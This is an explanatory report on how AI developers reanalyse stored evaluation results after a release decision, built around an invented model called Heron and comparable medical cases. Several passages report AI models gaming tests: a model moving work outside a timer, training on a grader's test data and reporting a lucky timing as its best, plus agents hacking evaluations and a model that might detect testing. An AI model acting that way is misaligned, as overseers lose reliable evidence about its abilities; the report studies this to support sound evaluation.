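# Reanalysing past AI evaluation results to support a conclusion already reached

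## How an AI evaluation becomes a decision, and what can happen to its results afterwards

Reanalysing past AI evaluation results to support a conclusion already reached means settling a question about an AI system, often whether it is safe enough to release, and later regrading, dropping, regrouping or reinterpreting the saved test results until they agree with the answer. The company that built the system, an outside tester or a regulator may do this. An evaluation here is a test that people run to inform a claim or decision about an AI system. Its stored results are all the records kept from the test: transcripts, grades, scores, survey answers and settings.

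Reanalysing old results is often right. Grading programs have bugs and answer keys contain mistakes, and a developer that finds one after release should fix it. But a needed correction can look identical in print to one made for convenience, and the motive is rarely recorded.

### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

Most of these release decisions fall under a safety framework, a developer's published policy linking evaluation results to safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it.

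Nine of those twelve frameworks contain thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will act differently, and it is usually stated in words. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model has "High" biological capability if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before release. (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) has since announced that the company will revise the framework.) No test measures "meaningful help" directly, so OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests, chosen beforehand, that suggest a model may have reached the real threshold.

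Turning an evaluation score into a decision takes judgment. OpenAI's determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how sound the tests were. Anthropic leaves more open, writing in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

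Many of the relevant tests are rule-out evaluations, which a model must fail for the developer to conclude that it lacks a dangerous capability. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, for example, let the company rule out that a model had reached its threshold for autonomous AI research by testing for an easier precursor ability, since a model without that ability presumably could not do the harder work either. If a model passes such a test, the developer can no longer rule out the dangerous capability on that basis, but has not shown that the model has it.

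OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its framework, in a forthcoming model named Astra, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*). Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

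The public learns about these decisions mainly from the system card, a report in which the developer describes a model's tests and the reasons for releasing it. The stated conclusion can be very short. For example, Anthropic states that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the threshold for automated AI research and is not close to substituting for the company's own researchers and engineers. Cards also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, then revised the model's scores on a set of health evaluations on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original runs. In June, Anthropic had corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. Both companies logged these changes at the top of the document, so readers can tell that it was revised.

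### One evaluation from start to finish

In an invented example, a developer has trained a model called Heron. The developer's safety framework has a threshold for models that could give a novice substantial help with dangerous laboratory work. The developer uses 200 questions about why a laboratory procedure went wrong as a proxy for this capability. It has set an indicative threshold of 60% and will treat the capability as ruled out if Heron scores below that.

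On 2 March the evaluation team runs the questions. Software sends each one to Heron and saves the whole exchange, along with the model version, the prompt and any errors. The next day a second AI model, the grader, compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong. The software then adds up the marks, which show that Heron got 124 of the 200 questions right, or 62%.

That is slightly over the line. The team sends a report to an internal safety group, whose experts read a sample of the transcripts and find the answers too bookish for a novice to act on. The group judges that Heron has not reached the threshold. On 9 March the company's leaders approve release without extra safeguards, and the next day the company releases the model with a system card that gives the verdict and the score. This roughly follows OpenAI's framework, in which a Safety Advisory Group receives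 a Capabilities Report and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. A more cautious group could have asked for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment, before recommending anything.

On 20 April, after a journalist asks about the 62%, an analyst at the company reopens the stored results. She finds 14 questions whose reference answers look ambiguous to her, all of which Heron got right. Without them, the score is 110 out of 186, or 59%. The company revises the card to say that, after a quality review, Heron falls below the indicative threshold.

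| Step | Date | What it leaves behind | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 2 March | Transcripts, settings, errors | Evaluation team; outside testers by arrangement |
| Grading | 3 March | Reference answers, a mark for each answer, the grader's explanations | Evaluation team; outside testers by arrangement |
| Scoring | 4 March | The total, 62% | Evaluation team, safety group |
| Recommendation | 6 March | The team's report, the group's reasoning | Safety group, leadership; other staff in summary |
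| Decision and release | 9–10 March | An internal record of the decision; the system card | The record: staff with clearance. The card: everyone |
| Reanalysis | 20 April | A list of 14 dropped questions, a new score of 59%, a revised card | The list: the analyst and her colleagues. The card: everyone |

On the revised card, Heron falls below the 60% line because of a choice somebody made in April. The 14 questions may have been faulty, and the analyst may not have meant to help anyone. With only 200 questions, the standard error on a score of 62% is about 3.4 percentage points, so neither 62% nor 59% is good evidence about which side of 60% Heron belongs on.

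### What defines the subject

A post hoc reanalysis is any new analysis of stored results that someone chooses after seeing those results, and it may be sound or unsound. It becomes a conclusion-serving reanalysis when the analyst's choices, or other people's acceptance of them, depend on whether they support a settled conclusion, which is a judgment that someone has already made, announced or acted on. The timing of these steps shows where the risk arises, but is not enough to determine whether a reanalysis is sound.

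- **The analyst has seen the results.** She knows the score is 62% and the line is 60%, so she knows which direction would help and roughly how far there is to go.
- **The conclusion is settled.** The company released Heron six weeks earlier, and a finding that the model had reached the threshold would now mean safeguards it did not build, or a recall.
- **She is free to choose the analysis path.** An analysis path is one complete set of choices leading from stored results to a reported finding. "All 200 questions, original grader, simple average" is one path, and "drop the ambiguous questions, then average" is another. Nothing written before 2 March obliged her to take either.

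The situation would be different if any one of these were missing. If she had struck the 14 questions in February, before anyone ran the test, she would have been cleaning up a question set. If the release decision were still open, the safety group could have compared 59% with 62% and asked why they differed. And if the company had adopted a rule in advance that two outside biologists would review every answer key and strike questions with doubtful answers, anyone's wishes would have had little influence on the April figure.

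### Confirmatory and exploratory analysis

Statisticians have long distinguished between confirmatory and exploratory analysis. A confirmatory analysis tests a claim by a procedure that the analyst fixed before seeing the results. An exploratory analysis searches the results for patterns, faults or explanations without a fixed procedure, and produces hypotheses. Science needs both, but using the same results for both is a problem, because data that suggested an idea will nearly always agree with it. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, uses the words prediction and postdiction for this contrast, and treats postdiction as a typical form of hindsight bias that leads to overconfidence and false positives.

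Even an analyst acting in good faith will find support for almost any prediction if they pick the test after seeing the results. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a paper on cognition with a registered analysis plan, warns that this can happen without the analyst noticing.

Some AI researchers already apply this distinction. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a paper on a system for generating personalised content, treated every case examined during development as diagnostic only. Before the formal test, the researchers fixed the dataset, the evaluator, the scoring rules and the stopping point. They also kept their failed attempts. Once they had seen the formal dataset, they could no longer tune a later version on those cases and then present them as independent confirmation.

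The boundary depends on dates, so timestamps can show which side of it an analysis falls on. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares two ways of letting a language model draw on a collection of documents. Its plan was on a public registry 44 minutes before the first score existed. However, one of the two test runs had started 77 minutes before registration, which broke the plan's rule about when runs could start. The paper reports this as a weakness.

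Heron's March score, measured against the 60% line, was roughly confirmatory, and its April score was exploratory. Fourteen answer keys look ambiguous, which is a good hypothesis about the test. To confirm that Heron scores below 60% on well-made questions, the company would have to write down what counts as ambiguous, use that rule to remove ambiguous questions from a new set, and then run Heron on the rest.

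### Why stored AI results invite reanalysis

One reason is that reanalysing an AI evaluation can take less work than reanalysing a drug trial, where a new measurement may mean calling the patients back. An AI evaluation leaves complete transcripts, and the grader is often a program, so an analyst can mark every answer again without rerunning the tested model. Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supports this as a routine step. The manual page *Scoring Workflow* includes sample code that grades one set of stored answers with four grader models and plots the results side by side. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists a command that excludes chosen questions from the totals of a finished run and another that scores them as empty attempts.

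Tools for editing scores and regrading runs are useful, and the software can keep a record of the changes. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, an analyst who edits a single score can record their name and a reason, and the original score stays in the file's history. Regrading a whole run also keeps the old scores by default, but the analyst can choose to overwrite them, which removes them from the file. By default, the file is stored in an ordinary folder on the machine that ran the test.

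Published analysis plans, which would limit the choice of analysis, are rare. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria. One criterion covers what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. None of the three cards stated such conditions concretely. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not specify how the tests would combine into a verdict. Three cards is a small sample, but Reed and colleagues chose them for being unusually detailed, so other companies' cards from that season were probably no better.

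AI companies' safety frameworks do not fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them and found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them. According to *Reproducibility*, AI research venues also did not require authors to register their experiments as of October 2025. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, does ask whether there was a public plan before the evaluation.

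There is a reasonable case for leaving developers some room for judgment, because the science of testing AI is young and a developer that binds itself to a rule may be relying on a bad test. Reed and colleagues accept this, and ask only that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk than expected, which the developers could later revise. That seems a modest request, and it would have helped with Heron, where there was a 60% threshold but nobody had written down what the company would do about a result of 62%.

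The party that can reanalyse an evaluation's results is usually the party that made the decision, so it has a stake in the answer. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because the old version gave it a reason not to declare thresholds crossed, since crossing one triggered very costly measures or even a pause. This does not show that anyone acted on the incentive. Williams and Freund add that the new policy still relies largely on self-reporting.

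Outside reviewers can check a company's conclusion only against the evidence they are given. MCNAIR had only public evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of a chemical and biological weapons threshold. METR had deeper access for a risk assessment described in its *Progress Report* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models and some non-public information. In its own tests, METR also found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the AI agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated, which a score alone would not have revealed. A reader of Heron's revised card has even less to check than MCNAIR did. The card gives a figure of 59% and the words "quality review", but the company has kept the 14 questions, their answer keys and Heron's replies private.

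## What separates conclusion-serving reanalysis from ordinary reanalysis

The definition of conclusion-serving reanalysis is hard to apply to a case like Heron's because it depends on what the analyst and her colleagues would have done if the new score had not supported the release, and no log file records that. Several criteria based on visible facts, such as the date of the analysis or who stood to gain from it, seem sensible and would be easier to apply, but each gives the wrong answer in some fairly ordinary cases.

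### Where the simpler criteria fail

A reanalysis can be legitimate even if it was done late. The date is the easiest thing to check, but rejecting every late analysis would make it impossible to correct a published score. Suppose Heron's grader had a bug that marked every answer containing the symbol µ as wrong. The team could only discover this after the run, and fixing it would be right whether they did so the next morning or two years later. Such mistakes are common. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for experiments on how AI affects human performance, cites a finding that about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

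Motive seems closer to what people object to, but it can mislead outsiders even when they know the analyst's motive. An analyst who badly wants Heron to be safe may only be applying an exclusion rule from January. Another who doesn't care about the answer may try three reasonable ways of handling ambiguous questions and send all three scores to a manager, who puts the lowest one in the card because it "looks cleanest". The manager may not notice having a motive, but the choice of score still depends on which conclusion it supports.

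Disclosure is good, but it doesn't determine whether a reanalysis serves a conclusion. If the company published the 14 dropped questions, the answer keys and both scores, outsiders could redo the work and judge it themselves, but somebody who knew that 62% was too high would still have chosen which questions to drop. Conversely, a developer that fixes the µ bug without telling its readers has treated them badly, but the new score is more accurate than the old one.

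Statisticians usually worry about analysis choices that depend on the results, which is closer to the distinction but also covers a lot of sound checking. If Heron had scored 0 out of 200, the team would rightly have suspected broken software because of the score. An analyst who excludes a trial because the transcript shows that the model found the answer key and copied from it is also making a choice that depends on what happened in the run. In both cases the analyst can describe the fault without mentioning which side of 60% the score is on, unlike someone who goes looking for faults because the score is on the wrong side.

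One could also ask whether the analysis was capable of going against the conclusion. Here Heron's reanalysis looks bad. All 14 of the dropped questions were ones that Heron got right, and removing right answers can only lower a percentage. If the analyst read only the 124 correct answers, then 59% was the kind of number she was going to get whatever the state of the answer keys. If instead she had found the same share of ambiguous questions among the 76 wrong answers, about nine more would have gone, leaving 110 right out of 177, which is 62% again. (A faulty answer key should, if anything, produce more wrong marks than right ones, so it is strange that all 14 were right.)

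However, excluding trials in which a model cheated will also usually lower its score, and few people would object to that. An analysis that could have embarrassed a company can still mislead the public if the company would not have published an embarrassing result.

### The reversal test

Given these failures, a better question is whether the same analysis would have been run, and accepted, if its result had been the opposite. This reversal test changes only the direction in which the alleged fault pushes the result and keeps everything else about the fault the same.

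Consider­ing a hypothetical case helps classify the April work on Heron. In it, the March score was 116 out of 200 (58%), safely under the line, and 14 of the questions Heron got wrong had equally doubtful answer keys. Dropping those questions would give 116 out of 186 (62%) and put a model that the company had already released over its own threshold. The April work was an ordinary correction if, in this case, someone would still have opened the answer keys and the company would then have revised the card to say that Heron exceeded the indicative threshold; otherwise, it served the conclusion. Probably no one would have opened the keys, since the journalist's question was about a score above the line.

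The test should cover which analyses get accepted, because organisations produce many more than they publish. An analyst may be even-handed while her managers approve only the results that suit them.

A reanalysis that fails the reversal test may still be correct, but it is weaker evidence because the company would have ended up with a reassuring number either way. Passing the test doesn't make an analysis good, because someone can apply a bad rule impartially.

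Asking whether a company would have run the same reanalysis if it had liked the original scores partly brings motive back in, since nobody can observe what the company would have done. But the question is about the company's procedure, and records often provide evidence of that even when they contain nothing about anyone's wishes. If a dated rule required the analysis, or if the company ran the same check on models whose scores it liked, it is easy to imagine the company doing the same here. This is much harder to imagine if the analysis has no precedent and began the day after an awkward phone call. The answer will usually be only "probably" or "probably not", but it is more relevant than a date.

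### Two routine steps in a system card

The test is most useful on small, routine evaluation decisions. Two appear in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

The card includes scores on automated research tasks, such as making code run faster or training a small forecasting model. Anthropic had used these tasks as rule-out evaluations. By April its recent models were passing nearly all of them, so the tasks could no longer rule anything out, and Anthropic said it did not use the results for its decision about the automated research threshold. Rescoring them therefore had low stakes.

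While running the tasks, Anthropic found a bug that had capped models at 200,000 tokens of context, even those able to handle a million. Context is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a token is a word or part of a word. Anthropic reran the tasks for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and put the updated scores in the table. It said the changes did not affect its earlier determinations.

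The rerun of Opus 4.6 with more context looks mostly like ordinary repair, because anyone can recognise the fault it corrected without knowing the scores. More context should help a model if it does anything, so the rerun was more likely to raise the scores than to lower them, and higher scores would have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which had judged the model short of the threshold. However, the table also compares Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview. A better score for the old model makes the jump to the new one look smaller, and an unusually large jump was one of the things Anthropic had to explain. The jump stayed large after the rerun. On a code optimisation task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup under the standard setup and Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold.

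To clear the rerun of suspicion completely, a reader would need to see the old scores beside the new ones and know whether someone noticed the bug in the code or while looking into a disappointing result. The reader would also need to know whether Anthropic reran every affected model, how many times it ran each one, and what score would have changed the earlier determination. It's hard to think of such a score, because the models were already past almost every rule-out line, so the assurance that nothing changed carries little information.

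The other step was to exclude trials. Mythos Preview had found two ways of cheating that Anthropic had not seen on these tasks before. In one task, which measured how fast a training program ran, it moved the real work into a function outside the timed portion, so the timer covered almost none of the work. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic used software to check all the transcripts for cheating, refusals, and faults in the tools or environment, and left every trial with such a problem out of the final scores. People then checked by hand all the trials with the maximum score.

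Excluding attempts in which a model cheated lowers its apparent ability, which suits a developer arguing that the model is not dangerous. The same checks also catch refusals and broken tools, which make a model look weaker than it is. A rule that excludes both kinds of attempt can move the score either way, and this counts in its favour. The manual check was more lopsided, since nobody seems to have looked as closely at the lowest scores as at the highest. This is defensible on tasks where the reported figure is the best attempt, because one missed cheat at the top would invalidate the result.

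Here a reader would need the number of excluded trials, broken down by reason and by model, which Anthropic did not give. Exclusions can change a score considerably. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, succeeds honestly in six, fails in two and cheats in two. Its success rate is 75% if the cheating attempts are left out, 60% if they count as failures, and 80% if they count as successes. There is a case for each, so the reader would also want to know whether Anthropic chose its treatment before these runs, and whether someone had to decide afterwards that the two new tricks counted as cheating.

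Even without the excluded trials, Mythos Preview cleared the levels that Anthropic equates with four and eight hours of human work on every task in the table, so the exclusions did not produce a convenient result. The company based its conclusion about the threshold mainly on its own experience of using the model, supported by a staff survey and a trend line.

### How it differs from p-hacking and its relatives

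Scientists already have names for several ways of getting a desired answer from data. These practices overlap with conclusion-serving reanalysis and with one another, but they differ in what the researcher changes after the results come in.

| Practice | What changes once the results are in | What it would look like with Heron |
|---|---|---|
| p-hacking | The analysis, until some result looks statistically significant | An analyst tries a dozen ways of comparing Heron with an older model and reports the one that shows a significant difference |
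| HARKing | The hypothesis | The company notices that Heron does badly on questions about glassware, then writes that it had expected this all along |
| Outcome switching | The measure that counts | The company demotes the 200 questions to a side result and leads with a test on which Heron scored lower |
| Selective publication | Which results the public sees | The company runs three tests and prints the two reassuring ones |
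| Training until the tests pass | The model | The company retrains Heron until it scores 59% |
| Conclusion-serving reanalysis | The analysis, or the standard for accepting one, until it agrees with a decision | The company drops 14 questions after release and keeps the new score because it is under 60% |

P-hacking is named after the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when that probability is below 5%, so someone who tries twenty analyses of pure noise should expect about one to qualify. The Mythos Preview card describes the model doing the same thing without p-values. After finishing a user's request to make some code run faster, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of them on identical code. It then recorded an unusually lucky time of 7.473 microseconds as its new best,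 although its own notes gave the stable median as about 7.58.

p-hacking is one way of carrying out a conclusion-serving reanalysis, but a single analysis can serve a conclusion too, if nobody would have accepted it with the opposite result. There is also a difference in what people are after. A researcher who p-hacks usually wants to find an effect, whereas an AI developer with a safety threshold usually wants to find nothing. This matters for the remedy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which makes it harder to announce an effect that isn't there. But a developer hoping to report that its model gives novices no significant help would find the stricter level a convenience.

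In HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), a researcher changes the claim to fit the results, whereas in conclusion-serving reanalysis they rework the results to support a claim already made. HARKing also requires pretending that the hypothesis came before the results, while a company can reanalyse results to support a conclusion and be open about when it did the work.

Selective publication requires no new analysis, since a developer can just leave a test out of the model card. It falls within the scope of this report when the omitted results are reanalyses, because readers then see only the ones that supported the conclusion already reached.

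Training until the tests pass is the least familiar of these practices outside AI. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 drew a forceful objection on this point. The card described running the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training. If a developer uses the results to steer training and stops when most of the tests pass, the released model is bound to pass most of them. It could do so because it had only learned to behave well on the tested cases, or because it was deceptive and could tell when it was being tested. The objection was that the card might have looked the same even if the model were dangerous.

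Anthropic staff who had worked on the assessment disputed this account of the release. They said they had not trained hard against the alignment tests, and that many of those tests were investigations that the testers adapted as they went, which a model cannot memorise as it can a fixed list. They also said they had never meant the assessment to prove the model safe. One of them conceded that the same worry applies to investigations, since a developer could also keep training until its best investigators stopped finding anything.

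The reply seems reasonable for that release, and the general argument still holds. Training to the test has the same defect as a reanalysis that fails the reversal test, because a failing result leads to another attempt and only a passing one ends the process. But when the developer has changed the model, outsiders need fresh tests that played no part in its training, whereas after a change to the analysis the original results still exist and someone else can go back to them.

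### Study 329: suspicious outsiders and somebody else's protocol

Medicine has a well-documented case of outsiders reanalysing past results. Study 329 was a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil. The drug's maker, SmithKline Beecham, later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). Between 1994 and 1997, the trial enrolled 275 people aged 12 to 18 with major depression and randomly assigned them to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older drug), or a placebo. In 2001, Martin Keller and his co-authors reported in a journal that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" in this group.

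The people who reanalysed Study 329 were not neutral. Doshi (2013) had called for abandoned and misreported trials to be republished, and named Study 329 as one of them. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) declared in *Restoring Study 329* that one team member was an expert witness for plaintiffs in cases about paroxetine, and that lawyers had paid another to analyse documents for a class action over the study. They acknowledged that readers might see an "intrinsic bias" in any group that had come together to question a published result.

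This late reanalysis, by people with a strong motive and a publicly stated suspicion, reversed the published conclusion. The original protocol named two main outcomes: the fall in a patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, and the share of patients who responded to treatment. It counted a difference of 4 points on the scale as clinically meaningful. Le Noury and colleagues found that scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference of 1.6, and that the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.20). About 67% of patients responded on paroxetine and 55% on placebo, which was also not a significant difference. Paroxetine did not do significantly better on any of the protocol's secondary outcomes either.

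The two sides hardly disagree about these figures. The new efficacy numbers matched those in the company's internal report, and the 2001 article had already shown that neither main outcome reached significance. The dispute is about four other measures of depression, which were not in the protocol and were the only ones to show a significant benefit. Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) say in *Response from the authors of the original Study 329* that they added these measures before anyone knew which patients had received which drug, because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited young people. The company's report does mention an analysis plan written about two months before the drug assignments were revealed. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for this plan but never received it.

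If the plan existed, the original authors cannot have chosen the four measures for their results. But they still decided, after seeing that both main outcomes had failed, to call the drug effective based on the added measures. It is hard to believe that they would have called it ineffective if the main outcomes had succeeded and the added ones had failed.

The reanalysis does better on the reversal test because the team had not designed the analysis, although anyone who had read the 2001 article knew roughly how the main outcomes would come out. SmithKline Beecham had designed it in the 1990s, when it had every reason to hope for a good result, and the initiative's general policy was to follow a trial's original protocol. The team also made the data available to others and sent its own analysis plan to GSK, which approved it in December 2013. If the protocol's outcomes had favoured paroxetine,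 the team would have had to say so or publicly break its own rules.

Their work on side effects is less secure because the protocol left more decisions to them. The protocol did not specify a dictionary for classifying side effects, so the team chose a modern one. They read the full case files of only 93 patients, 85 who had withdrawn and eight they already knew had become suicidal. They counted 11 paroxetine patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour, up from five in the 2001 article, and two placebo patients, up from one. The company had mostly classified such events as "emotional lability".

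Keller and colleagues object that the sample of files was not random and that the reviewers knew which treatment each patient had taken. Le Noury and colleagues say they did all their coding blind, and accept that classifying a few patients differently would change the totals. The direction of the finding is probably right, since Keller and colleagues also cite a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analysis of many trials in which antidepressants of this type roughly doubled the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in young people. But Le Noury and colleagues might have made different coding choices if they had been defending the drug, which is much harder to imagine for the efficacy results.

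The 2001 article is still in print. Its journal attached an expression of concern in September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

### Aducanumab: one company, two reanalyses

Biogen, the company with the most to gain from the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, reanalysed the drug's trial results, and the answer moved in its favour. It had tested the drug in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients in each. The main outcome was the sum of a clinician's ratings of memory, judgment and four other areas of life, with higher scores meaning worse dementia.

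Biogen stopped both trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, in March 2019 because an interim calculation predicted that they would fail. That calculation used data up to December 2018, according to University of Washington (2022) teaching material. Seven months after stopping the trials, with more data, the company announced that EMERGE had succeeded. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose worsened by 1.35 points and those on placebo by 1.74, a difference of 0.39, or 22% (p = 0.01), according to Heidebrink and Paulson (2024) in *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*. ENGAGE showed no significant benefit.

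Biogen had little room to steer its later analysis towards the result it wanted, though the timing and motive look terrible. It had declared its drug a failure, then gone back to the data and found a success potentially worth billions. But the interim calculation was a poor forecast. It assumed that the drug worked equally well in both trials and that its effect stayed constant over time, although Biogen had changed the dosing along the way. The later analysis used the fuller data and, as Dunn (2021) reports for the FDA, followed the statistical plan that Biogen had fixed in advance. The same plan also produced the negative result in ENGAGE, one of the two trials.

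Biogen had far more freedom in explaining why ENGAGE had failed. In 2017 it had raised the top dose for patients with a gene variant that increases the risk of Alzheimer's. It now argued that too few people in ENGAGE had received enough of the full dose. As evidence, it compared patients who joined after the change. The drug appeared to slow decline by 27% among the 886 in ENGAGE and by 30% among the 790 in EMERGE, according to *Exposure, Exposure, Exposure?*, an article on Alzforum, a site that covers Alzheimer's research.

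The dose explanation is plausible, since drugs often need a certain dose to work. But if the ENGAGE subgroup had shown nothing, it seems much more likely that Biogen would have looked for another difference between the trials than concluded that aducanumab doesn't work, and there were plenty of differences to try. Biogen did both analyses after the trials had stopped and wanted the same result from each. Only the analysis it had planned in advance gives much reason to think that Biogen would have treated a bad result as evidence against the drug.

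The FDA's own staff disagreed about EMERGE. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space* recounts that the clinical reviewers found the results on several measures "exceptionally persuasive", while the statistical review questioned whether the trial was still sound. Massie, the statistical reviewer, argued that the apparent benefit could come from the placebo group getting worse after the dosing change. According to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*, Peter Stein, who directed the agency's Office of New Drugs, replied that this argument relied on comparing subsets of patients within a treatment group, and that the drug's effect was very similar before and after the change. This is a fair answer to Massie, but if raising the dose made little difference in EMERGE, it is less clear that ENGAGE failed because patients received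 too low a dose, as Biogen argued.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the EMERGE trial could serve as the primary evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The agency approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021 through a different route, accelerated approval, which requires only that a drug improve a biological marker "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The marker was amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021), the head of the FDA's neuroscience office told the advisory committee's chairman that the agency had considered this route earlier in the drug's development, but that the advisers' meeting had not directly discussed it.

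The FDA had a legitimate case for approving aducanumab on its plaque results. The law allows this for serious diseases where some doubt about a drug's benefit remains, and the FDA required a further trial to settle the matter. But an early trial had already shown that aducanumab removed plaque, so a plaque analysis was not going to count against the drug. Plaque had also fallen in the ENGAGE trial, where patients on the drug did no better than those on placebo. If its advisers had endorsed the drug, it is hard to imagine the FDA turning to plaque to refuse it.

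Biogen took aducanumab off the market in February 2024 for what it called financial reasons (Gutis, 2020, *Aducanumab Setback?*, later update). The withdrawal is little evidence of whether the drug worked. Heidebrink and Paulson report that lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial that met all its planned endpoints. Biogen may therefore have been right that aducanumab helps a little at the full dose, but it wound down its trials of the drug without finding out whether it does.

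## How much a result is worth when the analysis was chosen afterwards

Biogen's planned analysis of EMERGE is better evidence than the explanation it later found for ENGAGE, and likelihood ratios show how large such a difference can be. A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if a claim is true than if it is false. A reader multiplies the odds they would have given the claim beforehand by this ratio. Starting from even odds, a report with a ratio of 16 brings the odds to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%, while a report with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

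### Trying several paths and reporting one

The claim is that Heron really belongs below its 60% line, and an analysis path is favourable if it puts the score there. Suppose any one path has a 0.8 probability of being favourable if the claim is true and a 0.05 probability if it is false. If the company had committed to a single path before the test, a favourable report would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.05 = 16.

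Now suppose the analyst can try k paths, and she reports a favourable one if she finds one and doesn't mention the others. Assume for now that the paths are independent, meaning that if we knew the truth about Heron, the result on one path wouldn't help us predict the result on another.

If the claim is true, each path has a 0.2 chance of being unfavourable, so the chance that all k of them are unfavourable is 0.2^k. She therefore finds something to report with probability 1 − 0.2^k. If the claim is false, each path has a 0.95 chance of being unfavourable, and by the same reasoning she finds something to report with probability 1 − 0.95^k. The likelihood ratio of her report is the first probability divided by the second:

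(1 − 0.2^k) / (1 − 0.95^k)

With one path, the ratio is again 16. With ten, the chance of a favourable report is almost exactly 1 if the claim is true and 0.40 if it is false, so the ratio is about 2.5, which takes a reader from 50% to 71%. With fifty, the ratio is 1.08, which takes them to 52%. The ratio falls because searching raises the chance of a favourable report much more for a false claim than for a true one. A true claim already has an 80% chance on the first path, so further attempts can add at most 20 percentage points, while a false claim starts at 5% and can gain up to 95.

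Most of the damage comes from leaving out unfavourable results. An unfavourable path has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.95 = 0.21, so it is nearly five times more probable if the claim is false. If the analyst had reported that only one of her three paths was favourable, a reader could multiply 16 by 0.21 twice and get 0.71, which is slight evidence that Heron belongs *above* the line. With ten independent paths, the full list would nearly settle the question, since a true claim should give about eight favourable results and a false one usually gives none or one. But if the company prints only the favourable path, its card looks the same whether the claim is true or false.

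### Paths that share the same transcripts

Different analyses of stored results are not independent, because they all start from the same transcripts. If Heron gave clearly wrong answers to 120 questions, no reasonable grader will score it above 60%. In the extreme case where every analysis must give the same result, trying fifty is no different from trying one, and the likelihood ratio stays at 16.

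Real cases fall between these extremes. As a simple model, suppose there is an 80% chance that the transcripts determine the result, so that all paths agree, and a 20% chance that the paths behave independently. With ten paths, the probability of a favourable report is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84 if the claim is true, and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12 if it is false. The ratio is 7.0, compared with 2.5 if the paths are always independent and 16 if they always agree.

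| Paths the analyst may try | Likelihood ratio, independent paths | Likelihood ratio, paths that agree 80% of the time | Reader's belief after the report, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 94% in both cases |
| 2 | 9.8 | 14.0 | 91% or 93% |
| 5 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 82% or 91% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 71% or 87% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 61% or 83% |
| 50 | 1.08 | 3.7 | 52% or 79% |

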